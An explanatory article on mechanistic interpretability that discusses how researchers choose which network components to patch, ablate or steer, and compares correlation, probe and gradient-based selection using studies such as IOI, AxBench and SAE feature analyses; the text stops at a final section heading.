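# How the choice of intervention target shapes interpretability conclusions

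## What an intervention target is and how one is chosen

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do and how they work together to compute its outputs. Much of the evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher runs a network on some input, changes one internal part during the run, and observes the effect on the output. If the change makes a language model worse at ending a sentence with the right name, the part probably plays some role in handling names.

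A network has far more parts than anyone can study closely, so researchers score all of them with a quicker procedure and run careful experiments only on the few that score well. The scoring procedure partly determines which parts appear in the published account and how important they look there.

### The candidates

Most of this research concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Each layer uses these vectors to compute an update, which it adds to them. After the final layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. An activation is the value that any internal part of the network takes on a given input.

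A component is any part that a researcher can change on its own. An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. At each position, it puts weight on some earlier positions ("attends" to them) and copies over part of the information there. A neuron is a single number inside an MLP, the block in each layer that processes every token separately. An edge is a connection between two parts. Changing the edge between two heads, for example, alters what the second head receives from the first, while every other part still receives the first head's original output.

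*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. This is one reason researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature, or latent.

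GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and a common test case, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The number of candidate edges depends a good deal on how the researcher draws the graph. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count 32,491. Of these, 28,512 run from one head to another, three for each connected pair, because a head uses its input in three separate roles (query, key and value). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives 10,296 possible edges for the same model, and *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), which counts every token position separately, gives about 590,000.

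An intervention target is the component, or set of components, that researchers choose to change in a study. There can be many candidates. SAEs commonly have tens of thousands of features, and Sharkey and colleagues mention one for GPT-4 with 16 million. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat each neuron at each token as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion candidates for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

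### One sentence, three runs

The usual worked example is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The task is to complete a sentence with its indirect object. In the paper's example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary".

To study this behaviour, a researcher needs an output metric, a single number that measures it. For IOI, researchers commonly use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this metric most, partly because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels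 out. Probability is less consistent because, by their account, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. It takes three runs. The figures here are invented, though the first is close to the real average:

1. The clean run uses the sentence above. The researcher saves the activation of every head. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is +3.5.
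2. The corrupted run uses the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so that Mary gives the drink and the right answer becomes "John". The metric is still Mary minus John, and it is now −3.5.
3. The patched run uses the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one head's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that head recomputes. The metric comes out at −1.4.

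Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is full recovery:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-1.4 + 3.5}{3.5 + 3.5} = 0.3$$

Restoring this one head recovers 30% of the behaviour. The researcher then repeats the third run for the other 143 heads.

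Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two sentences. A head that signals that some name should come next has roughly the same activation in both runs, so swapping one value for the other has little effect, even if the model depends heavily on that head.

The direction of the patch also affects which components a study finds. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two can disagree. If either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the output, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, so a sweep that noises one component at a time misses both. If the output needs both A and B, a sweep that denoises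 one at a time misses them instead.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher sets the activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input, so the last version overlaps with noising. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they used average activations over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who did what but keeps the grammar. The choice of replacement value matters. Li and Janson ranked GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs on IOI by the damage from zeroing each one, and this ranking correlated at only 0.590 with the ranking from patching in activations from a matched sentence with other names.

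Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the model's activations in order to change its output. With SAE features, ablation and steering become the same operation with different settings. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, write the edit as

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

where *h* is the original activation vector, *D* the dictionary of directions, *z* the strength of each feature on this input and *z′* the strengths that the researcher wants instead. Setting one entry of *z′* to zero ablates that feature, and raising it steers. The formula leaves alone whatever part of *h* the SAE failed to capture. Swapping in the SAE's full reconstruction would drop that part, and the measured effect would then mix the edit with the damage.

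### Score first, intervene second

Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes only 144 extra runs per pair of sentences, but patching 2.7 billion neurons one by one is impractical. Kramár and colleagues therefore begin with a "prefiltering step", which ranks every component using an estimate that takes little compute. They then patch the components individually, starting from the top of the ranking, in a stage they call verification.

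Verification removes false positives, which are components with a high estimate but no real effect. It doesn't recover components that the estimate wrongly ranked near the bottom, because researchers don't check that far down the list. Automated searches for circuits (sets of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour) work in much the same way. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they generally score or mask every edge, keep a sparse subset, and validate it by patching or ablation.

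The number that produces the ranking is the selection score. Four families of score are in common use.

Researchers use correlation and probe rankings to find components whose activations vary with a concept or behaviour. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "this prompt is harmful", from the activations. Neither ranking requires changing anything inside the network.

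Gradient attribution uses the derivative of the output metric with respect to each activation, often multiplied by the activation. One backward pass yields this derivative for every component. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested a score of this type in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. An earlier study had devised the score to choose which attention heads to prune.

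Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations to get a first-order estimate of the effect of activation patching.

Search by exact patching runs the interventions instead of estimating their effects. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works backwards, deleting each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. On a task about completing year ranges, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges.

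| Family | What it reads | What it costs | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation or probe ranking | Activations and labels | One forward pass per input, plus fitting the probe | How well a component predicts a concept or behaviour |
| Gradient attribution | Activations and gradients on one input | One forward and one backward pass per input, for all components | How sensitive the metric is to small changes in a component |
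| Attribution patching | Clean and corrupted activations, and gradients | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs, for all components | The effect of patching each component, to first order |
| Search by exact patching | The output after each intervention | At least one forward pass per candidate and pair of inputs | The effect itself, given whatever the search has already removed |

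Researchers accept estimates because exact patching takes so much computation. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) could not run exact edge patching on their larger models. Where they could run it, they used fewer examples because it took so long.

### What a study can conclude about its target

Having picked a target and intervened on it, a researcher might want to say any of the following:

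- The component has an effect: changing it moves the metric on these inputs.
- It has the largest effect: no other component, including those that nobody tested, moves the metric more.
- It is needed: the behaviour breaks down without it.
- It is specific to this behaviour: changing it leaves other behaviours roughly as they were.
- The behaviour is located here: this component or set does the work, and the rest of the network contributes little.

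A single patching experiment supports only the first statement. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. If overwriting the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, the result shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism.

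In one case from the IOI work, only the first of the five statements is true. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that act directly on the logits. They used path patching, which changes only what a head sends along chosen routes, in this case the routes to the output that bypass all other heads. Patching any of three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, in layer-and-head notation) caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads attend to the indirect object and copy it to the output, so Wang and colleagues named them Name Mover Heads.

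The three Name Movers do not all have the largest effects, though, because the screen counted only direct effects. Zhang and Nanda patched each head's whole output, which also captures its influence through later heads, and flagged heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With the logit difference as the metric and a swapped name as the corruption, they flagged only one of the three Name Movers but three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. The S-Inhibition Heads sit in earlier layers and act by steering the Name Movers' attention away from the wrong name, so a screen for direct effects misses them.

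The Name Movers are not needed either. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little until then took over their role. The researchers called the eight strongest of these Backup Name Mover Heads.

Specificity also looks doubtful. In a simulation where each Name Mover attended fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This looks like a general name-copying operation, which the model could presumably use on other text containing names.

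Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. It reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference when they ablate the heads outside it. The count leaves out the MLPs, which they did not analyse in detail, but the model could not do the task when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer.

Wang and colleagues found the redundant backup heads because they looked for heads that their first screen had missed. A study that stopped after that screen would have found three heads with a real effect and no sign of the redundancy. As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, redundant pathways can also make a feature look dispensable under ablation even though the model normally uses it, so a claim that a feature is necessary holds only for the interventions and inputs tested.

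### Three ways for selection to mislead

The score used to choose a target may measure the wrong quantity. A probe can find a layer where the network encodes a concept, but *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that this type of criterion cannot distinguish information the network encodes from information it uses.

The score may be a poor estimate of the right quantity. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching by treating the network as linear, and Kramár and colleagues found components with large real effects that it ranked far too low.

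A researcher may also reuse the score that selected a target as evidence about it. Someone who patches thousands of components, keeps the one with the biggest effect and reports that same number as its effect has partly selected for luck. *What Would Falsify It?* similarly warns that choosing a site by how an intervention there turned out biases the specificity test that follows.

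## Ranking by correlation: what a component encodes and what it does

Choosing intervention targets by correlation or probe score takes the least work, because it requires only activations and labels. But these scores measure how well a component's activation predicts the label, whereas an intervention tests how the output changes when the activation does. The two measurements can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, though correlation is still a reasonable place to start looking.

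### Three scores from activations alone

Suppose a researcher wants to find the neurons that encode grammatical number and has recorded activations for many singular and plural nouns. The label *y* is 0 for singular and 1 for plural.

The correlation score for a neuron is the covariance of its activation with *y*, divided by the standard deviations of both. The difference of class means is the neuron's average on plural nouns minus its average on singular ones. Probe weights come from fitting one linear classifier to all the neurons together,

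$$\hat y = b + \sum_i w_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron *i*, and then ranking the neurons by the size of $w_i$.

These scores can disagree on the same data because they treat scale differently. In an invented example, neuron A is always 1.0 on singular nouns and 1.1 on plural ones, while neuron B averages 2 on singular nouns and 6 on plural ones, but with a lot of overlap. A correlates perfectly with the label, and a least-squares probe gives A a weight of 10 and B a weight of 0. Difference of class means ranks B higher, at 4 versus 0.1 for A. The data don't show which neuron, if either, the model relies on when it chooses between "is" and "are".

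A component encodes a concept if someone could predict the concept from its activation. The model uses that information if changing it changes the output. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested the difference with amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has identified and then measures the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information.

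### Neurons in multilingual BERT

Antverg and Belinkov (2021; published at ICLR 2022) were the first to state clearly what this means for rankings of single neurons, in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. Researchers at the time usually trained a probe, used it to rank the neurons, and judged the ranking by the same probe's accuracy on the top *k* neurons. Antverg and Belinkov objected that this method doesn't separate the quality of the probe from the quality of the ranking, or test whether the model uses the neurons.

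They worked mainly with M-BERT, a multilingual language model that represents each word, at each layer, as 768 numbers. Nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes (tense, gender, number and so on) and three layers gave 156 configurations. In each one they compared three rankings:

- Linear ranks neurons by the average size of their weights in a linear probe.
- Gaussian assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve, and builds its ranking greedily, adding at each step the neuron that most improves the classifier.
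- Probeless, their own proposal, needs no classifier. It sums the differences of class means over all pairs of label values, $r_i = \sum_{z,z'} |q_i(z) - q_i(z')|$, where $q_i(z)$ is the mean of neuron *i* on words with value *z*.

To separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking, they gave the Linear and Gaussian classifiers every ranking in turn, including each one reversed and a random one. In almost half of the configurations, the results were as hoped, with neurons from the top of any ranking giving higher accuracy than random neurons, and random neurons giving higher accuracy than those from the bottom. In the rest, the choice of classifier affected accuracy more than the ranking did. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with random or even reversed rankings than the Linear classifier was with its own best neurons, and sometimes the reverse was true.

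Both patterns have explanations that have little to do with the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov inferred that the Gaussian classifier tends to memorise which word has which label, because its accuracy dropped less than the Linear classifier's in a control test with arbitrary labels. The Gaussian classifier also fails when few of the informative neurons have bell-shaped values. High probe accuracy on a study's top 50 neurons is therefore weak evidence that the study selected the right 50.

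Antverg and Belinkov then intervened on the neurons. For a word with one value of an attribute, they pushed the top *k* neurons towards the average for another value:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,\bigl(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\bigr)$$

The multiplier $\alpha_i$ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. They measured how often the model then predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" in place of "makes". Other errors, such as "prepared" in place of "makes", did not count. As *k* grows, this share rises and then levels off. The table gives the share at which it levels off and the number of neurons needed to reach it.

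| Attribute and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% with 60 | 26% with 150 | 38% with 30 |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% with 60 | 41% with 120 | 46% with 30 |
| Spanish number, layer 2 | 28% with 110 | 19% with 100 | 35% with 60 |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% with 150 | 16% with 140 | 40% with 80 |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% with 50 | 25% with 80 | 37% with 50 |
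| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% with 130 | 16% with 110 | 35% with 60 |

In the probing experiments, Probeless usually did worse than the other two, and Gaussian gave the best small sets of neurons. Here, Probeless does best in most rows and Gaussian does worst in all of them.

This is good evidence against Gaussian but weaker evidence for Probeless. The intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of the difference between its class means, and Probeless picks the neurons where that difference is largest. Its edits are therefore larger, and some of its lead may come from their size rather than from finding neurons that the model relies on more. Two other results fit that explanation. Probeless also caused more errors unrelated to the attribute, and it did no better than Linear on XLM-R, a second multilingual model.

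The result also depends on how one intervenes. Antverg and Belinkov first tried zeroing neurons, and in most configurations they could zero about 400 of the 768 in layer 2 without changing the model's predictions. For Spanish gender in layer 2, pushing the top 50 Probeless neurons produced the intended error on 37% of words, while zeroing the same 50 produced it on none. A researcher who had only tried zeroing would have concluded that the model doesn't use these neurons. In some configurations, zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing those from the top.

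### Why activation data cannot settle the effect of an intervention

SAE features have replaced neurons as the usual candidates, but researchers still often choose them by correlation. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen worked out mathematically which conclusions such a choice can and cannot support.

Their opening example uses Google's open model Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked the features with FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for dependence between features but uses only activations and outputs. It selected 39 features for matching countries to languages. Zeroing the feature it ranked first raised the probability to 0.353. Zeroing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, though that edit was only about a quarter of the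 size. A gradient estimate predicted both changes closely.

Guo and colleagues picked this favourable example after the main analysis, using a rule that required the gradient-based choice to win, and their argument doesn't depend on it. On prompts about Lebanon and Italy, the 23rd feature raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.01.

They define the quantity of interest as follows. Let *H* be the model's activations on a prompt, *F(H)* an output such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ*(H)* the edit that an intervention adds to the activations. The first-order effect of the intervention, averaged over prompts, is

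$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\bigr],$$

the size of the edit times the sensitivity of the output in that direction. They call this the intervention attribution. Attribution patching estimates the same kind of quantity.

Their first result is that activations and outputs alone do not determine α. Two prompts are enough to see why. Call their activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and take a direction *v*, of length 1, at right angles to the difference between them. Now compare the real output function *F* with an invented one:

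$$G(x) = F(x) + t\,v^{\top}(x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero at $x_1$, and also at $x_2$ because *v* is perpendicular to $x_2 - x_1$. So *F* and *G* have the same value on both prompts, and every correlation, class mean and probe weight is the same. But steering by a small amount ε along *v* changes *G* by ε*t* more than it changes *F*, and *t* can be any number. The data from the two prompts are therefore compatible with a large positive effect of steering, a large negative one, or none.

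The general version replaces the single difference with *V*, the set of all directions in which the activations vary across the prompts. If the average edit lies even partly outside *V*, the data are compatible with every value of α. Assuming the network is smooth doesn't help, because the added term is linear. Controlling the false discovery rate among the correlations, as knockoff selection does for SAE features, doesn't help either, because that method also uses only activations and outputs.

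How much this matters depends on how much of an edit lies outside *V*. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the median share was over 99.9%, largely because they compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so *V* had at most ten dimensions in a space of thousands. *V* would grow with more prompts, and they say that the figure does not describe all the prompts one might draw. Someone with a very large dataset could reasonably set aside this first result, but the second applies however many prompts there are.

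### Three sources of disagreement

A probe fitted to the model's output has a slope, and one can turn the slope into a prediction: multiply it by the amount that the edit moves whatever the probe reads. Guo and colleagues call this the probe-implied change, ρ. They proved that its gap from the first-order effect always splits into three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

Here *s* is the Stein residual, *c* is the omitted-variable term, and *e* is the edit-gradient covariance. For each term, the paper gives a toy case in which the other two are zero.

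| Term | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe predicts | First-order effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omitted variable | (*X*, *X*): two equal coordinates | the second coordinate | add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 |
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −½ | −1 |

In the familiar omitted-variable case, two neurons always carry the same value on natural prompts, but the model reads only the second. A probe on the first neuron finds that the output rises one for one with it, and so predicts that adding 1 to this neuron will add 1 to the output. The output doesn't change, because the intervention moves the first neuron without moving the second. SAEs make such cases likely because they often split a concept across several features that fire together. The same problem occurs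 when a probe reads the last token and the edit acts on earlier ones.

The Stein residual arises when the output is a nonlinear function of the activation. If the output is $x^3$ and the activations are −1 and 1, the line through the two data points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both. The probe measures the trend across prompts, whereas the effect of a small intervention depends on the function's slope at each prompt. The residual vanishes if the output is linear in the activation or if the activations are normally distributed. SAE feature activations are not normally distributed, because they are mostly zero.

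The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation because the size of the edit varies by prompt. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, but ablation removes whatever is there. In the toy case, a feature is off on half of the prompts and has strength 2 on the rest. The average edit is −1 and the average sensitivity is ½, so the probe's prediction is −½. But the model is sensitive to the feature only when the feature is on, which is also when the edit is large. Multiplying the edit by the sensitivity on each prompt and then averaging gives −1.

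In this last case, the actual effect of the ablation is also easy to work out. On half of the prompts the output falls from 1 to 0, and on the rest it stays at 0, so the average change is −½. The probe gives the right value, while the first-order effect is off by a factor of two. The probe is right because its line is fitted to prompts where the feature is on and prompts where it is off, and ablation turns the first kind into the second. When nothing else differs between the prompts, comparing them is equivalent to running the ablation. In a real network, a great deal else differs. Still, α describes small changes, and a full ablation may not be small.

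### How large the gap is in practice

Guo and colleagues made these measurements on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included country capitals, antonyms, simple addition and IOI. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 to measure effects, after removing ten prompts that appeared in both sets.

For the features that FDFI selected, the first-order effect of steering was a median of only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's slope, depending on the model. For the ten features per task with the largest probe slopes, the slope was about 130 to 400 times the measured steering effect and had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the features.

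The gradient estimate, by contrast, had the right sign for all 380 of these features and almost exactly the right size. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steering steps were so small that measuring their effect is close to measuring the gradient a second way. The median change in the probability of the answer was less than a tenth of a percent.

Guo and colleagues next took larger, more informative steps, steering each FDFI-selected feature by its highest observed activation. The gradient estimate was off by more than half its own value for 4% to 24% of the features. At five times that amount, the share rose to 65% to 74%. The gradient estimate was still closer than the probe's slope in nearly every case there, but neither predicted the effect well.

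Ablating one feature at a time is another independent check, planned in advance. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign 91% to 97% of the time and the probe 17% to 35%. The probe scored below chance largely because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. It read only the final token, where many SAE features never fire, so it predicted no change from ablating them. Averaging over all the tokens mostly fixed this problem, but the averaged probes still overstated the first-order effect and had the opposite sign for 16% to 54% of features.

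The accuracy of the gradient estimates also varies by model. Their correlation with the measured ablation effects was above 0.9 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B but only about 0.6 on the two Gemma models.

For choosing targets, the top of the ranking matters most. Guo and colleagues counted how often, across 28 combinations of model and task, each score ranked first the feature with the largest steering effect among those FDFI had selected. Picking at random would succeed about 3.3 times. For small steps, FDFI's own ranking succeeded 4 times, the probe's slope twice, and the gradient estimate all 28 times. In the same order, the counts were 3, 1 and 16 for steps of one maximum activation, and 2, 3 and 5 for steps of five. The order within FDFI's shortlist therefore carried almost no information about which feature to steer, and the gradient estimate lost most of its advantage at the largest steps.

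They also used six different rules to choose sets of up to ten features, then ablated each set on prompts not used to choose it. FDFI's set was chosen on the selection prompts, while the other rules used four fifths of the evaluation prompts and were tested on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The table shows how much larger the average change from ablation was for the gradient-chosen sets than for the others, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

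| Rule for choosing the features | Average lead of the gradient-chosen set | Combinations where the gradient-chosen set had the larger effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe slope | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference of class means | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

The gradient rule's lead over FDFI is uncertain. On Gemma-2-2B, FDFI's sets had the larger effect on average, and once Guo and colleagues allowed for variation between tasks, the overall difference could have been zero. They also designed this comparison after seeing their main results. The gradient rule picks the set with the largest predicted effect, so it should do well when sets are judged by how much they change the answer's probability, but researchers don't always want the largest change.

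Among the simple scores, the difference of class means did best and probe slopes did worst. Class means also beat probe weights in Antverg and Belinkov's interventions, which used a different kind of model and neurons instead of SAE features. Scale may partly explain this, because a component whose activation hardly varies can still have a large probe weight, as neuron A did, but removing it makes only a small edit. The sets chosen by probe slope did produce the smallest edits. But scale doesn't explain all the differences between methods, because the gradient-chosen sets still outperformed the probe, correlation and rank-test sets on every model after Guo and colleagues divided each effect by the size of the edit.

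### The dispute over steering with SAE features

In one case, the choice of features changed the verdict on steering with SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering a language model towards a concept. SAE features did worse than much simpler methods, and simply asking for the concept in the prompt did best.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attributed part of this to the choice of features. Researchers usually choose a steering feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, or at a description a language model wrote from those texts. This identifies features that detect a concept in the input. Arad and colleagues argued that steering needs features that produce the concept in the output, and defined a score for each role.

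Both scores start from the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits. This gives a list of the tokens that the direction would promote if it went straight to the output. Call the top 20 tokens ℓ. For the input score, collect texts that activate the feature strongly and note the token in each where the activation peaks. The score is the share of these tokens that appear in ℓ:

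$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

where *T* is the set of peak tokens.

The output score comes from an intervention. Run the model on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), amplify the feature strongly, and look at the predictions for the next token. Take the token in ℓ that ranks highest, with rank *r* and probability *p*, in a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens. Then

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \Bigl(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Bigr)\,p.$$

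A feature scores high if amplifying it makes the model likely to output one of the tokens in its list.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third tended to show the reverse. One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" (input score 0.82, output score 0.000005). Amplifying it does nothing at first, then makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing a sentence after "primary". A feature in layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its list (input score 0, output score 0.81), and amplifying it at the right strength produces a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

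Their first steering test counted how many tokens from ℓ appeared in each generated text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while keeping random subsets of the same size did not change it. This test is partly circular, since the output score already measures whether the feature promotes tokens from ℓ. Part of the gain comes from using later layers, where the average was about 0.8 without any filter.

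AxBench is a fairer test because a language model judges whether each text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The figures below combine these three judgements for Gemma-2-9B, and higher is better. LoRA is a light form of finetuning, and ReFT-r1, from the AxBench paper, learns a steering direction from weakly labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
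| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of class means (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

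Compared with Arad and colleagues' unfiltered rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is correct relative to the published result. The unfiltered rerun scored higher than that result, by a wide margin at layer 31. They suggest that a different sample of instructions, or instability in the model that judges the texts, might explain the difference.

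Filtering also makes the comparison with other methods uneven. The benchmark pairs each concept with one SAE feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept as well. The filtered average therefore covers only the concepts for which the SAE has a working feature, while the published averages for the other methods cover all the concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't switch to one that the SAE handles better.

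So feature selection explains a real part of SAEs' poor performance in AxBench, but probably less than the headline figure suggests, and prompting remains far ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) also argued that the benchmark understated how well SAEs can steer. They got SAE steering close to the level of LoRA by selecting and labelling features with a supervised pipeline, but this gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they need no labelled data. They also report that the parts of their pipeline based on interpretability alone already picked features with a surprisingly strong causal link to their labels, which goes somewhat against the other evidence here.

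### Choosing many features at once

AxBench steers with one feature per concept. Many other methods combine a hundred or more features. They usually score every feature by how much its activation differs between good and bad examples, then keep the top *k*. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that this selection method is not the best choice. They tested four such scores, based on mean activation, frequency of activation, both together, and mutual information. The tasks were to make a model's text more positive, to make it less toxic, and to control which source of knowledge the model relies on when two conflict.

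As *k* rose from 100 to 1,500, success improved quickly and then levelled off or fell, which means many of the lower-ranked features were useless or harmful. A second test fixed *k* at 100, kept the top 50 features, and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of the random sets beat the true top 100. The best of 32 noisy results will often beat a single one even when all the sets are equally good, so this is weak evidence that those sets were better. It does suggest that a feature's exact rank between 50 and 150 matters little.

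Liu and colleagues blame feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these features fire strongly and score high, while others score low even though they would steer just as well. To recover the low-scoring ones, they start with the high-scoring features and add those with the most similar directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. This improved the success rate in all 24 comparisons on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, though the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was 4.5 points, from 80.8% to 85.3%, on reducing toxicity with Llama-2-7B.

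Liu and colleagues infer that some low-scoring features would steer well, partly because these features point in nearly the same direction as a linear probe. But a probe direction shows where the model encodes a concept, and their explanation leaves a gap by assuming that the SAE features closest to that direction also carry its effect. Tiwari and colleagues set out to test whether they do. We might expect the small gains if similarity to a probe is only a rough guide to which features steer well.

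### What correlation rankings are good for

Correlation can still be useful as a first pass. Antverg and Belinkov found that the top neurons of their three rankings overlapped more than expected by chance. When they pushed neurons towards another value, those from the top of every ranking did better than random ones, and those from the bottom had no effect. Liu and colleagues keep the statistical scores as a coarse filter and then refine the choice. Guo and colleagues say that such statistics remain useful for finding candidates, but that a claim about an intervention's effect needs evidence about that intervention.

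In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show where a ranking of this kind works and where it stops being reliable. They noticed that small chat models answer introspective questions in a narrow, repetitive vocabulary, and ranked SAE features by how much their average activation differed between answers with and without that vocabulary. In each of three models, the ranking led them to a feature that the model uses, since suppressing it cut the vocabulary to between 9% and 40% of its usual rate.

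The feature descriptions were less dependable. On Qwen3-1.7B, one highly ranked feature fired most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI, so its label was "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature moderately made the model switch to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and amplifying it strongly eliminated the disclaimers, although the label implied that they would become more frequent. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, but a similar switch on Gemma-2-2B was clean.

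If a correlation ranking is only a source of candidates, a researcher should test the whole shortlist rather than just the first few entries. The choice of activations used for the ranking also affects which features it can find. In the data from Guo and colleagues, 548 feature-task pairs had a non-negligible first-order effect under ablation. In 213 of them, the feature never fired at the final token, so a ranking based only on feature activations at that token would have missed all 213.

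## Gradient estimates and the error of treating the network as linear

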